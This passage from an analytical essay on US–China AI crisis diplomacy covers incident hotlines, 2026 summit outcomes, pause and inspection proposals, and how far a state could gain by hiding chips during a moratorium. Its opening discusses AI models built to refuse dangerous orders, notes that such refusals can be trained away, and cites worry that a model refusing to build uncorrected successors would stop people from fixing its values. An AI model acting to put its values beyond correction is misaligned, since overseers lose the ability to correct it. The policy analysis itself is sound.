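The stronger option is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that would make it impossible for State B to threaten State A's survival later. State B might build AI that can't design certain weapons, or that refuses to help threaten another country even when State B's government orders it to. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply train the refusal away. State A would also have to confirm that no other powerful AI existed, which brings back the problem of hidden sites. Since AI helps to build its successors,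 each model would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. Patell and Guest point out that this refusal would be dangerous if the first model's values were wrong, because people could no longer correct them.

They suggest more modest near-term steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and making those documents hard for a few officials to change. Hardware that blocks dangerous capabilities might take several years to develop. Each step is weak alone, but State A doesn't need certainty. With the illustrative figures used earlier, lowering the chance that State B would exploit its success from 40 to 20 percent would cut State A's overall risk from 6 to 3 percent.

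### What the United States and China have agreed

The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

The two governments tried again in May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not include chip export controls.

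Later that month the leaders agreed to set up the incident channel and to hold the next round of talks in November. Their armed forces will also sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", its new name for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI". This could cause confusion, because an American warning about a "super intelligence incident" might concern anything from a faulty chatbot to an intelligence explosion.

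As far as is publicly known, the channel is not yet a working crisis hotline. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who will staff it, which incidents count or what either side should do after an alert. A finished hotline would still be useful only if someone answered, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

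When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it would not slow AI research. At the same meeting, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The published outcomes so far include no pause or inspection.

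### Proposals for slowing or overseeing AI

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, comes closest to addressing runaway AI self-improvement. He proposes American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That delay would be longer than State A's eight weeks and would interrupt the self-improvement loop that State A fears. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and an American law would not bind China. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

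Two other proposals are international. On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. Neither proposal could help in a crisis that began tomorrow, but they could help in a later one if they produced trained inspectors, agreed definitions and lists of data centres. A general declaration about human control would not produce these.

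### What could be ready in eight weeks

The following times are rough estimates, based partly on the past inspections.

| Step | If the two states start during the crisis | If they have prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Reach someone who can negotiate | Days or weeks | Hours |
| Exchange lists of data centres and chips | Two to four weeks, with little time to check them | Already done |
| Switch off the main sites | A day or two after leaders agree | A day or two after leaders agree |
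| Put inspectors in those sites | About three weeks after leaders agree | About five days after a request |
| Check what running chips are doing | Not possible | Possible only after more research |
| Look for hidden sites | Satellites, spies and informants | The same, plus a chip registry |

If nothing has been prepared in advance, a shutdown is the only step that could stop the work quickly, so it should come before the inspections. Suppose leaders agree to a pause at the end of the second week. If State B switches its chips off at once, it will still have six weeks of work left when inspectors arrive about three weeks later. It would have only three weeks of work left if it kept the chips running until then. Until the inspectors arrive, satellite images of idle cooling towers would give State A some evidence that the shutdown was real.

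State A would have to offer something in return, such as switching off its own research sites on the same day and promising not to attack during the pause. That promise would be a temporary version of the one in Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium. State A should also ask to see the site named in its intelligence report, as the IAEA did in North Korea, even though this would reveal some of what it knew. State B's list of sites would be of very little use if it left that one out.

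A pause would not undo State B's progress, because State B would keep its weights and methods. But if inspectors could report a restart within a day, State A would have almost six weeks' warning of a breakthrough, so it would no longer have to attack now for fear of missing its last chance.

### Whether a cheat would win

Sedensky reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up. The broader objection to a pause is that an honest state stops while a dishonest one continues in secret and wins. In models of a moratorium, a state's willingness to pause also depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do.

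How much a cheat gains depends on the length of the pause and the size of the hidden site. Suppose State B has a million chips, hides 50,000 and switches off the rest for twelve weeks. In Cotra's simple model, if AI does all the research, the hidden site works at 5 percent of State B's normal speed. It makes about four days of ordinary progress during the pause and would need 120 weeks to finish the remaining six weeks of work. If all of State B's human researchers secretly kept working too, the hidden project would run at 22 percent of normal speed and need about 27 weeks, but thousands of people would have to keep the secret.

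State B has less to fear from a short pause than it might think. In the earlier example of stolen weights, State A trails by 13 weeks of State B's ordinary progress and has half as many chips. Even if State A cheated by using every chip it had throughout a 12-week pause, it would gain only six weeks and still be behind.

Crude checks can be enough for a short pause but not for a year-long one, because a hidden project with human researchers would finish about halfway through the year. Governments would have to use the first weeks to start the chip registry and workload checks that a longer pause needs, though some of those checks depend on research that could take years.

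This calculation would change if researchers at the hidden site found a way to make each chip ten times as productive, because they could then finish in twelve weeks, just as the pause ended. A project that needed only a few more days of computing could also finish at a hidden site.

State B could also use a pause to copy its model weights to more places, disperse its chips or repair the security flaws that State A had hoped to exploit. By agreeing to a pause, State A would give up some of its ability to sabotage State B later, so it might reasonably ask for inspectors to stay after the machines were switched back on.
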